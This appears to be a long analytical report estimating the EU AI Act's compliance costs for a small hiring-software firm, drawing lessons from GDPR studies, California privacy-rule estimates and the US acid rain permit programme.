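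Prices from outside assessors are firmer evidence because customers pay them. The certification company BSI charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality system under the Act (BSI, 2025). In 2021, the Commission assumed a rate of €1,000–2,000 a day. BSI's total also depends on the number of staff, sites and AI systems, so a large company's bill will be higher.

### A small and a large provider

The Munich company has one high-risk system and sales of €12 million. Suppose a larger provider has 20 such systems and sales of €2 billion. The table applies the 2021 amounts to both companies, first assuming they already have a quality system and follow normal good practice, then assuming they start from nothing. Neither company needs an outside assessor.

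| | Munich company | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system in place | €7,000 (0.06% of sales) | €140,000 (0.007%) |
| Starting from nothing | €351,500 (2.9%) | €760,300 (0.04%) |
| Yearly maintenance of a new quality system | €71,400 (0.6%) | €71,400 (0.004%) |

Starting from nothing, the small company pays about €351,500 per system and the large one about €38,000. The large company's figure is too low, because its quality system would have to cover more people and products and would cost more than €330,000. Even if the quality system cost ten times that amount, the large company would pay only about 0.2% of its sales.

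The two rows for the Munich company differ by a factor of 50, so its first task is to find out how much of a quality system it already has. Comparing its existing procedures with the draft standard takes a few days and will narrow the budget range more than any published estimate can.

Maintenance may matter more to the company than set-up. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. If the company's 80 employees cost €70,000 each, it would spend about €75,000 a year on all regulation. Maintaining a full quality system at €71,400 a year would nearly double that.

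### How many systems are high-risk

The Commission assumed in 2021 that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In a 2022 survey of European AI start-ups, a third or more expected to be in that group. The two figures measure different things, because the start-ups were judging their own products against a draft law, while the Commission's share covers all AI systems, including many routine ones. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, also challenged the assumption in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, which called the draft's definition of high-risk AI expansive and asked for a substitute assessment.

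Estimates for the whole economy depend heavily on this share. The table applies it to the Commission's highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, using 4.5% in one column (the middle of the officials' 4–5% range) and the consultants' full 17% in the other.

| Share of systems that are high-risk | Yearly cost at 4.5% of investment | Yearly cost at 17% of investment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €146 million | €553 million |
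| 15% | €439 million | €1.7 billion |
| 33% | €965 million | €3.6 billion |

The highest total is 25 times the lowest, although both are based on the same estimates of hours and wages, so two organisations can cite the same study and reach very different conclusions.

The European Commission kept the 5–15% range in its November 2025 staff paper. It started from 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees that use AI, assumed that a third of them also develop it and that 10% of those developers are affected, and arrived at 7,425 companies. The paper reports 1,250 firms slightly above the small-business limits, but its own assumptions give about 520.

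The Munich company's only product is certainly high-risk, so none of this affects it. A firm with 20 AI systems might have one high-risk system at the Commission's lowest share or seven at the start-ups' share, so it should classify each system before it budgets.

### California's official estimates

California has estimated the cost of two sets of rules under its consumer privacy law that resemble parts of the EU Act. One requires businesses that process personal data in risky ways to carry out a risk assessment. The other requires businesses to provide notices and an opt-out when they use automated tools for significant decisions, including hiring. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the state's estimates for the draft rules. State economists based these estimates partly on interviews with industry.

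| Draft rule | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 120 hours, or $6,768 | 18–36 hours |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 hours, or $21,874–32,810 | 36–108 hours |

A business covered by both rules would pay about $28,600–39,600 in the first year. That is close to the EU study's €29,277, but the similarity is weak evidence that either estimate is accurate, because the duties differ and both estimates multiply assumed hours by average wages.

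Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the state's figures are too low. The state assumed that employees would do the work for an average of $56.40 an hour. A small firm that hired a consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the risk assessment instead of $6,768. Rinehart also objects to how the state averaged three scenarios, in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to comply.

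As a further check, Rinehart asked three AI models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude and Grok gave 400–580 hours for the first risk assessment, several times the official estimate of 120, while ChatGPT gave 90–250. These answers aren't measurements, and the models may have repeated complaints about red tape from their training data. But all three estimated that later years would cost more than the state assumed, so that part of the budget is worth checking.

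Official estimates of paperwork can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 US Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### What companies say they are paying for

Interviews can show which tasks take companies' time. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The researchers chose participants for their range of views, so the results can't show how common each view is.

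Several companies complained of doing the same work twice. The bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German rules on bank risk management at "more or less 90%". If so, most of a bank's compliance cost should already be in its budget, provided that regulators accept one set of documents for both.

A legal software firm said each change to its product now had to go through an extra round of legal and compliance review, which delayed development. Estimates based on hours of paperwork leave out the value of that lost time.

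Empion, which also develops AI for human resources, is the closest match to the Munich company. It started risk analyses and testing early, and its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, regarded documentation as part of good engineering. This supports the Commission's view that careful firms already do some of the work, although a company speaking under its own name has reason to sound prepared. At Tiplu, a medical software company, the head of compliance was unsure what the company already had to do and what it could postpone in favour of innovation.

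### How news of regulation changes managers' plans

Chang and colleagues found that companies invested less while unusual rules were pending, and news of AI rules may affect managers in a similar way. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested this in an online experiment with more than 1,000 managers in the United States. They randomly assigned managers to a control group or to read one of four messages about:

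- a possible general AI law, on the model of the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require large firms to assess their own AI systems;
- regulation by the agency for the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care;
- existing law that already applies to AI, including liability, employment and civil rights law;
- data privacy law, on the model of California's.

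The managers then rated the importance of five issues: job losses, bias, safety, privacy and transparency. They also said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, from none to ten or more. The average was about 3.4.

All four messages reduced the number of processes in which managers planned to adopt AI and made them rate safety as more important. None changed their view of job losses, and results on the other issues varied between messages. The researchers' Brookings article, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that the trade-off between more concern and less adoption was stronger in smaller firms. The trade-off appeared in health care and retail but not in the car and transport industry.

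Managers were also asked to divide a hypothetical AI budget. On average, they gave 22% to research and development, 19% to hiring, 16% to training, 15% to strategy, 15% to buying software and 13% to computing and data. Every message except the one on privacy raised the share for strategy by two to three percentage points. Managers took most of this from training existing staff and buying software. They also planned to hire more managers, but not more technical, office, service, sales or production workers.

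If the employers who buy the Munich company's hiring software react the same way, its sales could fall well before December 2027. The company could also spend more of its own budget on planning and less on using the tools it plans for.

The experiment measured managers' intentions a few minutes after they read a message. They spent no money, and they might have forgotten the message by the next budget meeting. The reminder of existing law also lowered planned adoption, so some of the effect may come from thinking about legal risk rather than from expecting a new rule. Managers who had followed the regulatory news for years might react less.

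### Patents and start-ups after the 2021 proposal

The impact assessment noted that AI providers might shift investment towards uses outside the high-risk list. It gave the example of hiring software that might be profitable only if its maker didn't have to prevent discrimination against women. Some of Hacker and colleagues' interviewees reported that firms were avoiding high-risk products and that investors were sceptical. Interviews can't show how many start-ups never launched or failed to raise money for this reason.

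Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, looked for an effect of the EU AI Act on patents. They counted European Patent Office applications for core AI techniques such as neural networks and compared the yearly average for 2016–2020 with the total for 2021, the year the Act was proposed. Applications from the EU rose by 98%, against 79% for the United States and 102% for the rest of the world. Among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, a common sign of quality, the rise was 127% for the EU and 105% for the United States.

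They also built a "synthetic EU" from other countries, weighted so that their past patenting resembled the EU's. The United States made up half of it, and the UK, South Korea and Switzerland made up smaller shares. After the proposal, the real EU's share of patents in AI was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic EU's. To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation for each of the 11 comparison countries as if it had made the proposal. Gaps of that size were common, so the result is consistent with the proposal having no effect.

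The study doesn't show a fall in AI patenting, but it could easily have missed one. It has only one year of data after the proposal, and many inventions patented in 2021 came from research that began before anybody had read the draft. The EU also spent heavily on chips and digital research in this period, which could have hidden a negative effect of the Act. Patents on neural networks are also a poor guide to whether small companies kept building hiring tools.

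Tomić and Dragičević found that differences in regulation explained only about 2% of the gap between EU and American research spending. They used a general index of product market regulation, so the result is weak evidence about AI rules in particular. Overall, the evidence doesn't support claims that European AI collapsed after 2021, but it can't rule out losses among the firms the Act affects most.

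### Whether AI will make it cheaper to wait

Many compliance tasks consist of testing software, collecting records and writing reports, which AI systems can increasingly do. O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, both expect AI to run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and draft disclosures much more cheaply. They propose that lawmakers write "automatability triggers" into AI laws, so that a duty takes effect only once AI has cut the cost of meeting it below a set level.

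This gives firms a reason to wait. A technical file that takes a month of staff time in December 2026 might take a few days a year later, and the standards should be closer to final by then.

The saving depends on which costs AI can reduce. Records and information for users make up €8,017 of the supplier's €21,513 in the 2021 study, so halving them would save about €4,000, or 19%. Testing costs more, and AI can help with that too. The biggest possible saving is on the quality system, where halving even the lowest set-up estimate would save about €96,500. But getting staff to follow a procedure takes much longer than writing it with AI.

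Other costs will fall less. The company may need to collect new data, retrain its model or redesign the product so that a recruiter can overrule a ranking. Someone also has to check what the AI wrote before signing the declaration of conformity, because the company remains liable for errors. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining costs to be larger than the law professor Paul Ohm does. Ohm has argued that the cost of complying with regulation will fall close to zero.

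Cheaper drafting also gives companies one reason not to wait. If AI can produce a first version of the technical file for a few hundred euros, a company loses little when a standard changes and it has to rewrite the file. Waiting for better tools makes most sense for expensive work that AI will soon do well, such as large test programmes, and least sense for work that depends on people, such as training staff to run a quality system.

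## What happened to firms that prepared early or late for GDPR

GDPR gave companies about as much warning as the AI Act gives makers of hiring software. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, the EU adopted it in spring 2016, and it began to apply on 25 May 2018, more than six years after the proposal. Researchers have tracked what companies did around that date, so GDPR is a test of whether firms use a long notice period and whether those that do fare better.

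### What firms could foresee

In 2013 the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned the consultancy London Economics to survey businesses about the proposed GDPR. London Economics (2013) questioned 506 people responsible for data protection at UK companies and found that 87% couldn't estimate what the proposal would cost them. According to the ICO's *Report highlights uncertainty on cost of EU data protection reform*, 82% couldn't say what they were already spending on data protection, so they had no baseline for estimating the added cost.

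Out-Law News (2013) reported that nobody in the survey could accurately describe all ten main provisions of the proposed GDPR, and that 40% were wrong about every one. A few large organisations, which were better able to give a figure, also skewed the average cost, so a small firm that used that average in its budget would have been planning for a much bigger company's expenses.

Governments estimated the total effect of GDPR but disagreed on whether firms would gain or lose. The European Commission (2012) estimated that differences between member states' laws cost about €3 billion a year and forecast that a single law would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. The UK Ministry of Justice replied that the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits, according to a 2012 report by the law firm Hunton, *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals*. As late as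 September 2023, Körner, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in a written question, *Benefits of the GDPR*, how large the yearly gain had turned out to be.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, estimated that GDPR raised production costs by €18.1 billion a year across the EU industries they studied, nearly eight times the saving the Commission had promised. The two estimates could both be right, because the Commission counted what firms would save by following one law instead of many, while Demirer and colleagues counted the extra cost of holding and protecting data. But the comparison suggests that the Commission's headline figure left out the larger effect.

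### When firms acted

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, 6,759 sites in all. They scanned the sites about once a month from January to October 2018, with three scans in May, and used archived copies to check earlier privacy policies. Half of the policies changed in the month before 25 May 2018. More than 60% had not changed in 2016 or 2017, although the law was final for most of that time.

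After the deadline, progress almost stopped. In the following month, another 118 sites updated policies they had not changed since early 2016. Of the 1,281 sites that had no privacy policy in January, 931 still had none at the end of May.

Most sites changed what they told visitors but not how they used data. Privacy policies grew from an average of 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, but the number of tracking services per site didn't change significantly between January and June. Only 37 sites stopped tracking visitors who hadn't given explicit consent.

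Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, counted the vendors on more than 27,000 websites. Vendors are the outside companies that supply services such as adverts, visitor statistics and video. They scanned each site 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France. The average site had 14.5 vendors just before the law applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. About three-quarters of the fall came between the scan of 23–24 May and the scan of 25–28 May.

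By the end of 2018, average vendor use was back above its starting point. Only the use of advertising vendors, which had fallen by 24%, was still 6% below where it started. Some of the recovery would have happened anyway, since vendor use had risen by 6% in the year before the deadline.

Johnson and colleagues scanned sites only once before the deadline, so their own data can't show whether some sites had already cut vendors. Other data suggest that vendor use was stable or rising until then. Peukert and colleagues also saw no early change, and they too found a drop after May 2018. The drop probably happened, since two studies found it, even though Degeling and colleagues didn't detect it in their smaller sample.

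Companies took longer to reduce the data they stored themselves. Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare about 16,000 firms operating only in Europe with a similar number operating only in the United States. Data storage followed the same trend in both groups until GDPR applied. The European firms then stored 12.9% less data than the American firms in the first year and 25.7% less in the second.

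| What researchers measured | Before | Just after 25 May 2018 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular EU sites with a privacy policy | 79.6% in January 2018 | 84.5% | About 1 point higher by autumn |
| Popular EU sites with a cookie notice | 46.1% in January 2018 | 62.1% | About 1 point higher by autumn |
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 after a week | Above 14.5 by December |
| Data stored by European firms, compared with American ones | No difference in trend | Gap begins to open | 25.7% less in the second year |

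Polls gave very different estimates of how many firms would be ready for GDPR. A 2018 poll by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that 10% of firms expected to comply before May 2018. The consultancy Capgemini reported that 78% had expected to be ready in time, but only 28% considered themselves compliant a year later. Firms in the first poll may have taken "before" to mean well ahead of the deadline, and those in the second were probably optimistic. The website studies are better evidence because they recorded what firms did.

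### Why most of them waited

GDPR's text is vague on many points. It requires firms to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" in light of the risks, the cost and the state of the art, so two similar firms could reach different conclusions about what they had to do. Guidance also arrived late. European regulators did not explain which foreign websites count as targeting people in the EU until November 2018, six months after the law began to apply. In an earlier version of *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) noted that regulators did not make clear until 2019 that websites should normally rely on consent when vendors process visitors' data.

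Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, and none for cookies until December 2020. By the middle of 2019 they had already received 144,376 complaints, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (2019). In a survey by the board that coordinates them, 21 of 30 national authorities said they had too little money, staff or technology.

The 2020 version of the paper models a website owner's decision whether to comply like a decision whether to evade tax. The owner compares what the site earns by ignoring the law with the expected fine, which is 4% of the owner's revenue multiplied by the owner's estimate of the chance that a regulator will impose a fine. Suppose a publisher with yearly revenue of €1 billion, all from advertising, puts that chance at 5%. Its expected fine is 0.04 × 0.05 × €1 billion, or €2 million.

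Complying would cost this publisher far more. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which advert prices fell by half when advertisers couldn't identify visitors through cookies. If 10% of visitors refused cookies and the publisher respected that, it would lose 0.1 × 0.5 × €1 billion, or €50 million. That is more than the largest possible fine, €40 million, even if a regulator were certain to impose it. This comparison leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage and orders to stop processing data, but it explains why a commercially minded site might wait to see whether anybody enforced the law.

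The same model could explain the rebound. As months passed without fines, sites probably thought enforcement was less likely and went back to vendors they had dropped. One pattern in the data fits this explanation. The cuts lasted longer at sites whose visitors came mainly from countries where businesses considered the regulator strict.

Firms could also easily put off some tasks. A website can drop a vendor by deleting a few lines of code, and the scans show that thousands of sites did so within days.

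Firms acted quickly where the duty was clear. GDPR requires companies to tell the regulator about serious data breaches, and they reported 89,271 in the first 12 months after it took effect, compared with 945 in the six months before. Some small services, including Instapaper and Klout, withdrew from Europe instead of complying.

Many more sites changed their cookie banners after regulators acted. At the turn of 2022 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and Google then changed its banner across the EU. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 sites in 30 countries. The sites' compliance rate, based on whether a banner had a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. It was higher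 in countries whose regulators had issued more guidance and taken more action. This is a correlation, and regulators may be more active in countries where firms care more about privacy.

Buying a ready-made banner often didn't solve the problem. Dimova and colleagues compared 18 suppliers of banner software and found a reject button on 55% of pages using one popular product and 13% of pages using another. Website owners chose to make most of the improvements. A company that buys compliance software for the AI Act should likewise check its output against the law.

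### Whether early movers did better

The main studies of GDPR compare European firms with American ones, or the same firms before and after May 2018. They don't separate firms that complied early from those that complied late. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) comes closest. Its robustness check removed the 30 days on each side of the deadline, in case early or late compliance had distorted the results, and the estimates barely changed. But the check doesn't show which group fared better, and the paper notes that very few websites complied before the deadline.

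People usually cite Capgemini's survey as evidence that complying with GDPR benefits firms. As YouGov summarises it, firms that complied outperformed those that didn't by an average of 20%. According to MarTech's *GDPR-compliant companies outperforming peers across a wide range of metrics*, compliant firms also reported more online transactions and reached more consumers with their campaigns.

Selection could explain all of this, since a well-run company with money to spare is more likely both to finish a compliance project and to grow, whether or not compliance causes growth. The executives also rated their own compliance and success, and someone proud of one may overrate the other. The survey compared compliant firms with non-compliant ones, so a firm that finished in a hurry in May 2018 counts the same as one that started in 2016.

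A convincing study would need firms that prepared early for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. For example, if some national regulators published practical guidance months before others, researchers could compare similar companies on either side of a border.

Until somebody does this, there is only indirect evidence. Websites that waited until the last week faced little risk of a fine for more than two years. Those that built consent banners early did so before regulators had settled what counted as valid consent, so some would have had to rebuild them. But two years after the deadline, European firms in the cloud data were still adjusting how much data they stored. Starting such slow work in 2016 would have given a firm a better chance of complying on time. The Munich company's quality system is also slow work.

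### What it cost small and large firms

In the surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite, the estimated cost of complying with GDPR ranges from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. Averages range from $3 million to $13.2 million, depending on who took part. The small firms in those surveys probably had far more than 80 employees, since $1.7 million would be more than a tenth of the Munich company's yearly sales.

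Demirer and colleagues inferred costs from behaviour instead. Firms use computing power to process data, and they can only partly replace one with the other. If data becomes more expensive, a firm will use slightly more computing per gigabyte. The researchers measured how strongly firms had reacted to changes in cloud prices before GDPR, then estimated how much the price of data must have risen to explain how European firms changed afterwards. In their model, a 20% rise in the price of data increases the ratio of computing to data by only about 8%, so a modest shift in the ratio implies a large rise in the cost of data.

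On average, firms behaved as if GDPR had made data 22% more expensive. The figure was 28% for software companies and 15% for manufacturers. It was about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

Total costs rose much less, because storing data is a small part of what firms spend. Variable production costs rose 0.62% for software firms, 0.16% for services and 0.08% for manufacturing. A software company with variable costs of €10 million would pay about €62,000 more a year, close to the €71,400 that the Commission's consultants estimated for maintaining a full quality system under the AI Act.

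These estimates leave out fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, which burden small firms most. They also leave out multinationals and depend on the assumption that, without GDPR, computing in Europe would have followed the same trend as in the United States.

Estimates of lost profit vary more. The working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at firms operating in the EU, and that profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average. *GDPR* (2025), a paper by the French regulator CNIL, cites a 2024 article by Frey and Presidente that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and no fall in their sales. These estimates are too far apart for a firm to budget from any one of them.

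Small websites also lost a larger share of their traffic than large ones. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) compared traffic that GDPR covered with traffic that it didn't on 6,387 websites. Average weekly visits were 4.9% lower after three months and 10% lower after 18 months, with losses still growing during the first wave of enforcement. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21% and the largest tenth 9%, while about a quarter of all sites gained visitors. The researchers think visits fell mainly because sites found it harder to advertise to new users and people became more aware of data collection.

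*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, describes interviews with 12 practitioners in which compliance likewise seemed "reasonable and doable" for large organisations but a heavy burden for smaller ones. The review also covers a study in which 15 British technology start-ups often put their compliance effort in the wrong place.

Investors seem not to have priced in the costs of GDPR beforehand. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* reports on 1,013 American companies, some of which had to comply because they handled Europeans' data. The companies that had to comply lost 0.6–1.1% of their market value, or $42–76 billion in total, in the week the law became enforceable. The law had been final for two years by then, so share prices would have reacted earlier if investors had fully anticipated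 its cost.

### How large vendors gained market share

When websites cut vendors in May 2018, they tended to keep the biggest ones. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% within a week, driven by the relative gains of Google and Facebook. Websites may have seen well-known vendors as less of a legal risk, or as having better products.

The increase in concentration seems to have come from the websites' decisions rather than visitors' choices, because it happened whether or not a site asked for consent. Customers preparing for a new law may therefore drop a small supplier even if its product complies. This could happen to the Munich company in 2027 if employers reduce the number of AI tools they have to check. Having its documents finished would help it stay on their list.

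The increase in concentration faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. Websites' use of privacy software suppliers more than doubled. Johnson and colleagues didn't observe prices, so they can't show whether the large vendors used their stronger position to charge more.

### The benefits that studies may miss

CNIL argues that economists have measured the costs of GDPR but mostly overlooked its benefits to firms. CNIL's *The economic impact of GDPR, 5 years on* lists the benefits as a better reputation with customers and partners, stronger IT security, knowledge of what data the company holds, and savings in daily operations. CNIL's *The economic impact of GDPR* says that employing a data protection officer is often profitable. CNIL adds that many studies cover online advertising, which the law affects most, and that their results would overstate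 the cost for the rest of the economy.

*It may be a pain in the backside but…* (2021) reports interviews with 14 senior executives at six companies in the UK and Ireland. They said that complying with GDPR had also modernised their systems, improved their risk management and brought their customer databases up to date. These benefits would keep their value even if the law changed.

The evidence on benefits is thinner than the evidence on costs, though. Fourteen interviews can show that benefits exist but not how large they are, and CNIL accepts that they are difficult to observe. CNIL also enforces the law whose benefits it describes. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the literature and found that most, though not all, of it documented harm to firms.

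GDPR can be both expensive and poorly enforced in the same country if some firms comply fully and others don't, or if firms spend heavily on policies and notices without changing what they do with data, as many websites did in 2018. When both are true, firms that complied fully paid costs that their competitors avoided. CNIL disagrees with critics who make both claims, arguing that they can't both be true in the same country at the same time. It concedes that GDPR tends to favour large companies, which have more resources for compliance, and says that it audits them more often.

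### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act gave firms less time than GDPR did. The legislature passed it in June 2018 and it applied from 1 January 2020. An economic assessment prepared for the state's attorney general in August 2019 put the initial cost of compliance at about $55 billion, or 1.8% of the state's yearly output. It assumed average costs of $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees, $100,000 for one with 20 to 100, and $2 million for one with more than 500. At those rates, a firm of 80 people would pay $1,250 per employee and a firm of 5,000 would pay $400.

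The $55 billion total is an assumed average cost multiplied by the number of businesses, so any error in the average carries through. The state later estimated the cost of its rules on automated decisions in much the same way. Later research hasn't settled whether $55 billion was too high or too low. Economists have studied the law's effects on lending and on the value of customer data, but those effects don't show what firms spent on complying.

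In 2019 Capgemini asked American firms whether they would be ready for the California Consumer Privacy Act, and 70% said yes. Capgemini thought many of them were too optimistic, because European firms had fallen far short of their own predictions for GDPR. A company that plans around its competitors' readiness should also discount what they claim.

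## What happened when firms invested ahead of environmental rules

The GDPR studies do not show whether firms benefited from preparing early. Economists have better data on American power plants, which report their fuel, equipment and emissions to federal agencies. The best-studied case is the US acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990. Its limits took effect in 1995, so utilities had over four years to prepare.

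### Permits, scrubbers and low-sulphur coal

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The programme aimed to cut power plants' emissions to half their 1980 level without requiring any particular equipment. Each generating unit received a fixed number of permits a year, with one permit covering one ton of sulphur dioxide. Its owner could sell spare permits or keep them for later years. From 1995 to 1999 the programme covered 263 of the largest and dirtiest units, plus some that joined voluntarily. From 2000 it covered nearly all fossil-fuel plants and set tighter limits.

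A utility that expected to run short of permits could buy more, burn cleaner coal or install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the gas going up the chimney. A scrubber took two to three years to order and build, so a utility that wanted one for 1995 had to commit by 1993, and it couldn't get the money back. In 1995 the average scrubber cost $267 per ton removed, of which only about $65 was running cost.

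Switching to low-sulphur coal cost $153 a ton on average. Utilities that bought this coal month by month could return to dirtier coal at any time, but many signed contracts for several years to fix the price and couldn't easily switch back until the contracts ended.

The best choice depended on the permit price. In 1993 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, forecast a 1995 price of $273, at which the average scrubber would roughly break even. The actual price averaged about $105 in 1995 and 1996.

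In *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, Montero and Ellerman (1998) found where EPRI's forecast went wrong by reproducing it in a model of the permit market and correcting its assumptions one after another.

| Correction to the forecast | Modelled price in 1995 | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| None (EPRI's forecast) | $273 | |
| Cheap western coal | $173 | 60% |
| Plants that joined voluntarily, and credits for early cuts | $163 | 6% |
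| Heavier use of plants with scrubbers | $151 | 7% |
| Investments that utilities couldn't reverse | $106 | 27% |

The shares depend partly on the order of the corrections. The model explains the general level of prices but not their later swings, such as the near doubling between late 1997 and mid-1998.

The largest error came from the government's deregulation of rail freight in the 1980s, which had little to do with the acid rain programme. Deregulation made it cheap to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest, and power plants there began to burn it because it saved them money. By 1993 this had cut emissions by about 2 million tons a year, so utilities needed far fewer cuts to stay within their permits.

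Irreversible investment then pushed the price down further. Suppose, with invented figures, that utilities must cut emissions by 100 tons. Those with scrubbers cut 50 tons and those that switch to cleaner coal cut the other 50, and in each group every extra ton costs $6 more than the last. The 50th ton costs $300, which sets the permit price. If the required cut falls to 70 tons and both groups can adjust, each cuts 35 tons and the price falls to $210. But utilities that have already built scrubbers keep running them because that costs less than buying permits. The scrubbers still remove 50 tons, so the coal switchers cut only 20 and the price falls to $120.

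### What utilities had already built

By 1995 utilities had fitted scrubbers to about 27 units, which accounted for 45% of that year's emission cuts. Ellerman (1998) reports in *Electric Utility Response to Allowances* that most utilities had planned as if they could trade permits only among their own plants, because in 1993 there was hardly a market to rely on. An executive who ran out of permits would be in more trouble than one who overspent, and utilities could almost always recover the cost of environmental equipment from their customers.

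Firms that invested early cut their emissions more than they needed to. The 24 utilities whose permits didn't cover their expected emissions needed to cut 1.5 million tons in 1995, and they cut 3.2 million. The Southern Company received more permits than it would have used without any cuts, yet it cut its emissions by 40% to save permits for after 2000. In 1993, EPRI forecast that the industry would need to cut 2.5 million tons to stay within the 1995 cap, but it needed to cut only 0.6 million.

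A better forecast was available at the time from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) first permit auction, held in March 1993, where the price was $131. Many experts thought this was too low and blamed the auction's design and the caution of utilities. Illinois Power took the low prices seriously, cancelled two planned scrubbers and bought permits instead. Like today's betting markets on AI laws, that early market had few traders, but its buyers were companies that needed the permits.

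A utility with an average scrubber paid $267 to cut a ton of emissions that it could have covered with a $105 permit. That comparison overstates the loss, because the scrubbers helped lower the permit price. Without the irreversible investments, the modelled price is $151, which still leaves a loss of $116 a ton. The loss wasn't entirely due to bad forecasting, since utilities received bonus permits for most scrubbers and some built them to protect local miners of high-sulphur coal. Montero and Ellerman assumed that utilities would have made about a third of the scrubbers' cuts whatever permit price they expected.

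Utilities that had switched to cleaner coal without a long contract could correct their mistake by switching back. From 1995 to 1996, the emission rate rose by 4.6% among the 386 units without scrubbers that were in the programme in both years, as some returned to cheaper, dirtier coal.

Overinvestment was also less costly because utilities could keep unused permits. Before 1995, analysts expected utilities to have saved about 6 million permits by the end of 1999. By 1998 the estimate had risen to 10–12 million, and utilities could use these permits to delay spending under the tighter limits.

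### What the programme cost and saved

The EPA's forecast of the total cost was about right, although the forecast of the permit price was badly wrong. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, report that utilities spent about $700–900 million a year in 1995 and 1996, against a forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. The permit price reflects the cost of cutting one more ton of emissions, while the total includes all the scrubbers that utilities had already paid for. The low permit price in 1996 therefore did not reduce what a company had already spent in 1993.

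The savings from trading were smaller than forecast. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015) compared the costs of older coal plants in 2002 with what they would have paid if every plant had to meet the same emission rate. Trading saved $210–240 million a year, while the EPA had forecast $689–973 million in 1992. One reason for the gap is that emissions in 2002 were still above the programme's final cap, because utilities were using permits they had saved.

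Trading also moved pollution, because plants in thinly populated western areas sold permits to plants in the more crowded East, where each ton harmed more people. Chan and colleagues estimated that health damage was $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had emitted only what its own permits allowed. This estimate covers more plants than the savings estimate and uses a different comparison, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

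### How accurate cost forecasts are in general

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared regulators' forecasts with later measurements for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, mostly American. They called a forecast accurate if the result fell within its stated range or within 25% of the forecast.

| What the regulator forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
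|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The abstract compares 12 forecasts of total cost that were too high with six that were too low, but the six comes from the row on unit costs. Only two forecasts of total cost were too low. The version Harrington and colleagues published a year later covered 28 rules. Total costs were below the forecast for 14 of them and above it for three.

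Cost per unit matters most to a company because it is closest to what the company itself will pay. The EPA and the US workplace safety regulator (OSHA) overestimated the unit cost of six rules and underestimated it for six others. Their forecasts of total cost were often too high because they had overestimated how much firms would have to do. For example, OSHA overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect. In other cases, firms spent less because they didn't comply. Total spending on OSHA's coke oven rule was far below the forecast, but the cost per unit was higher than OSHA had expected.

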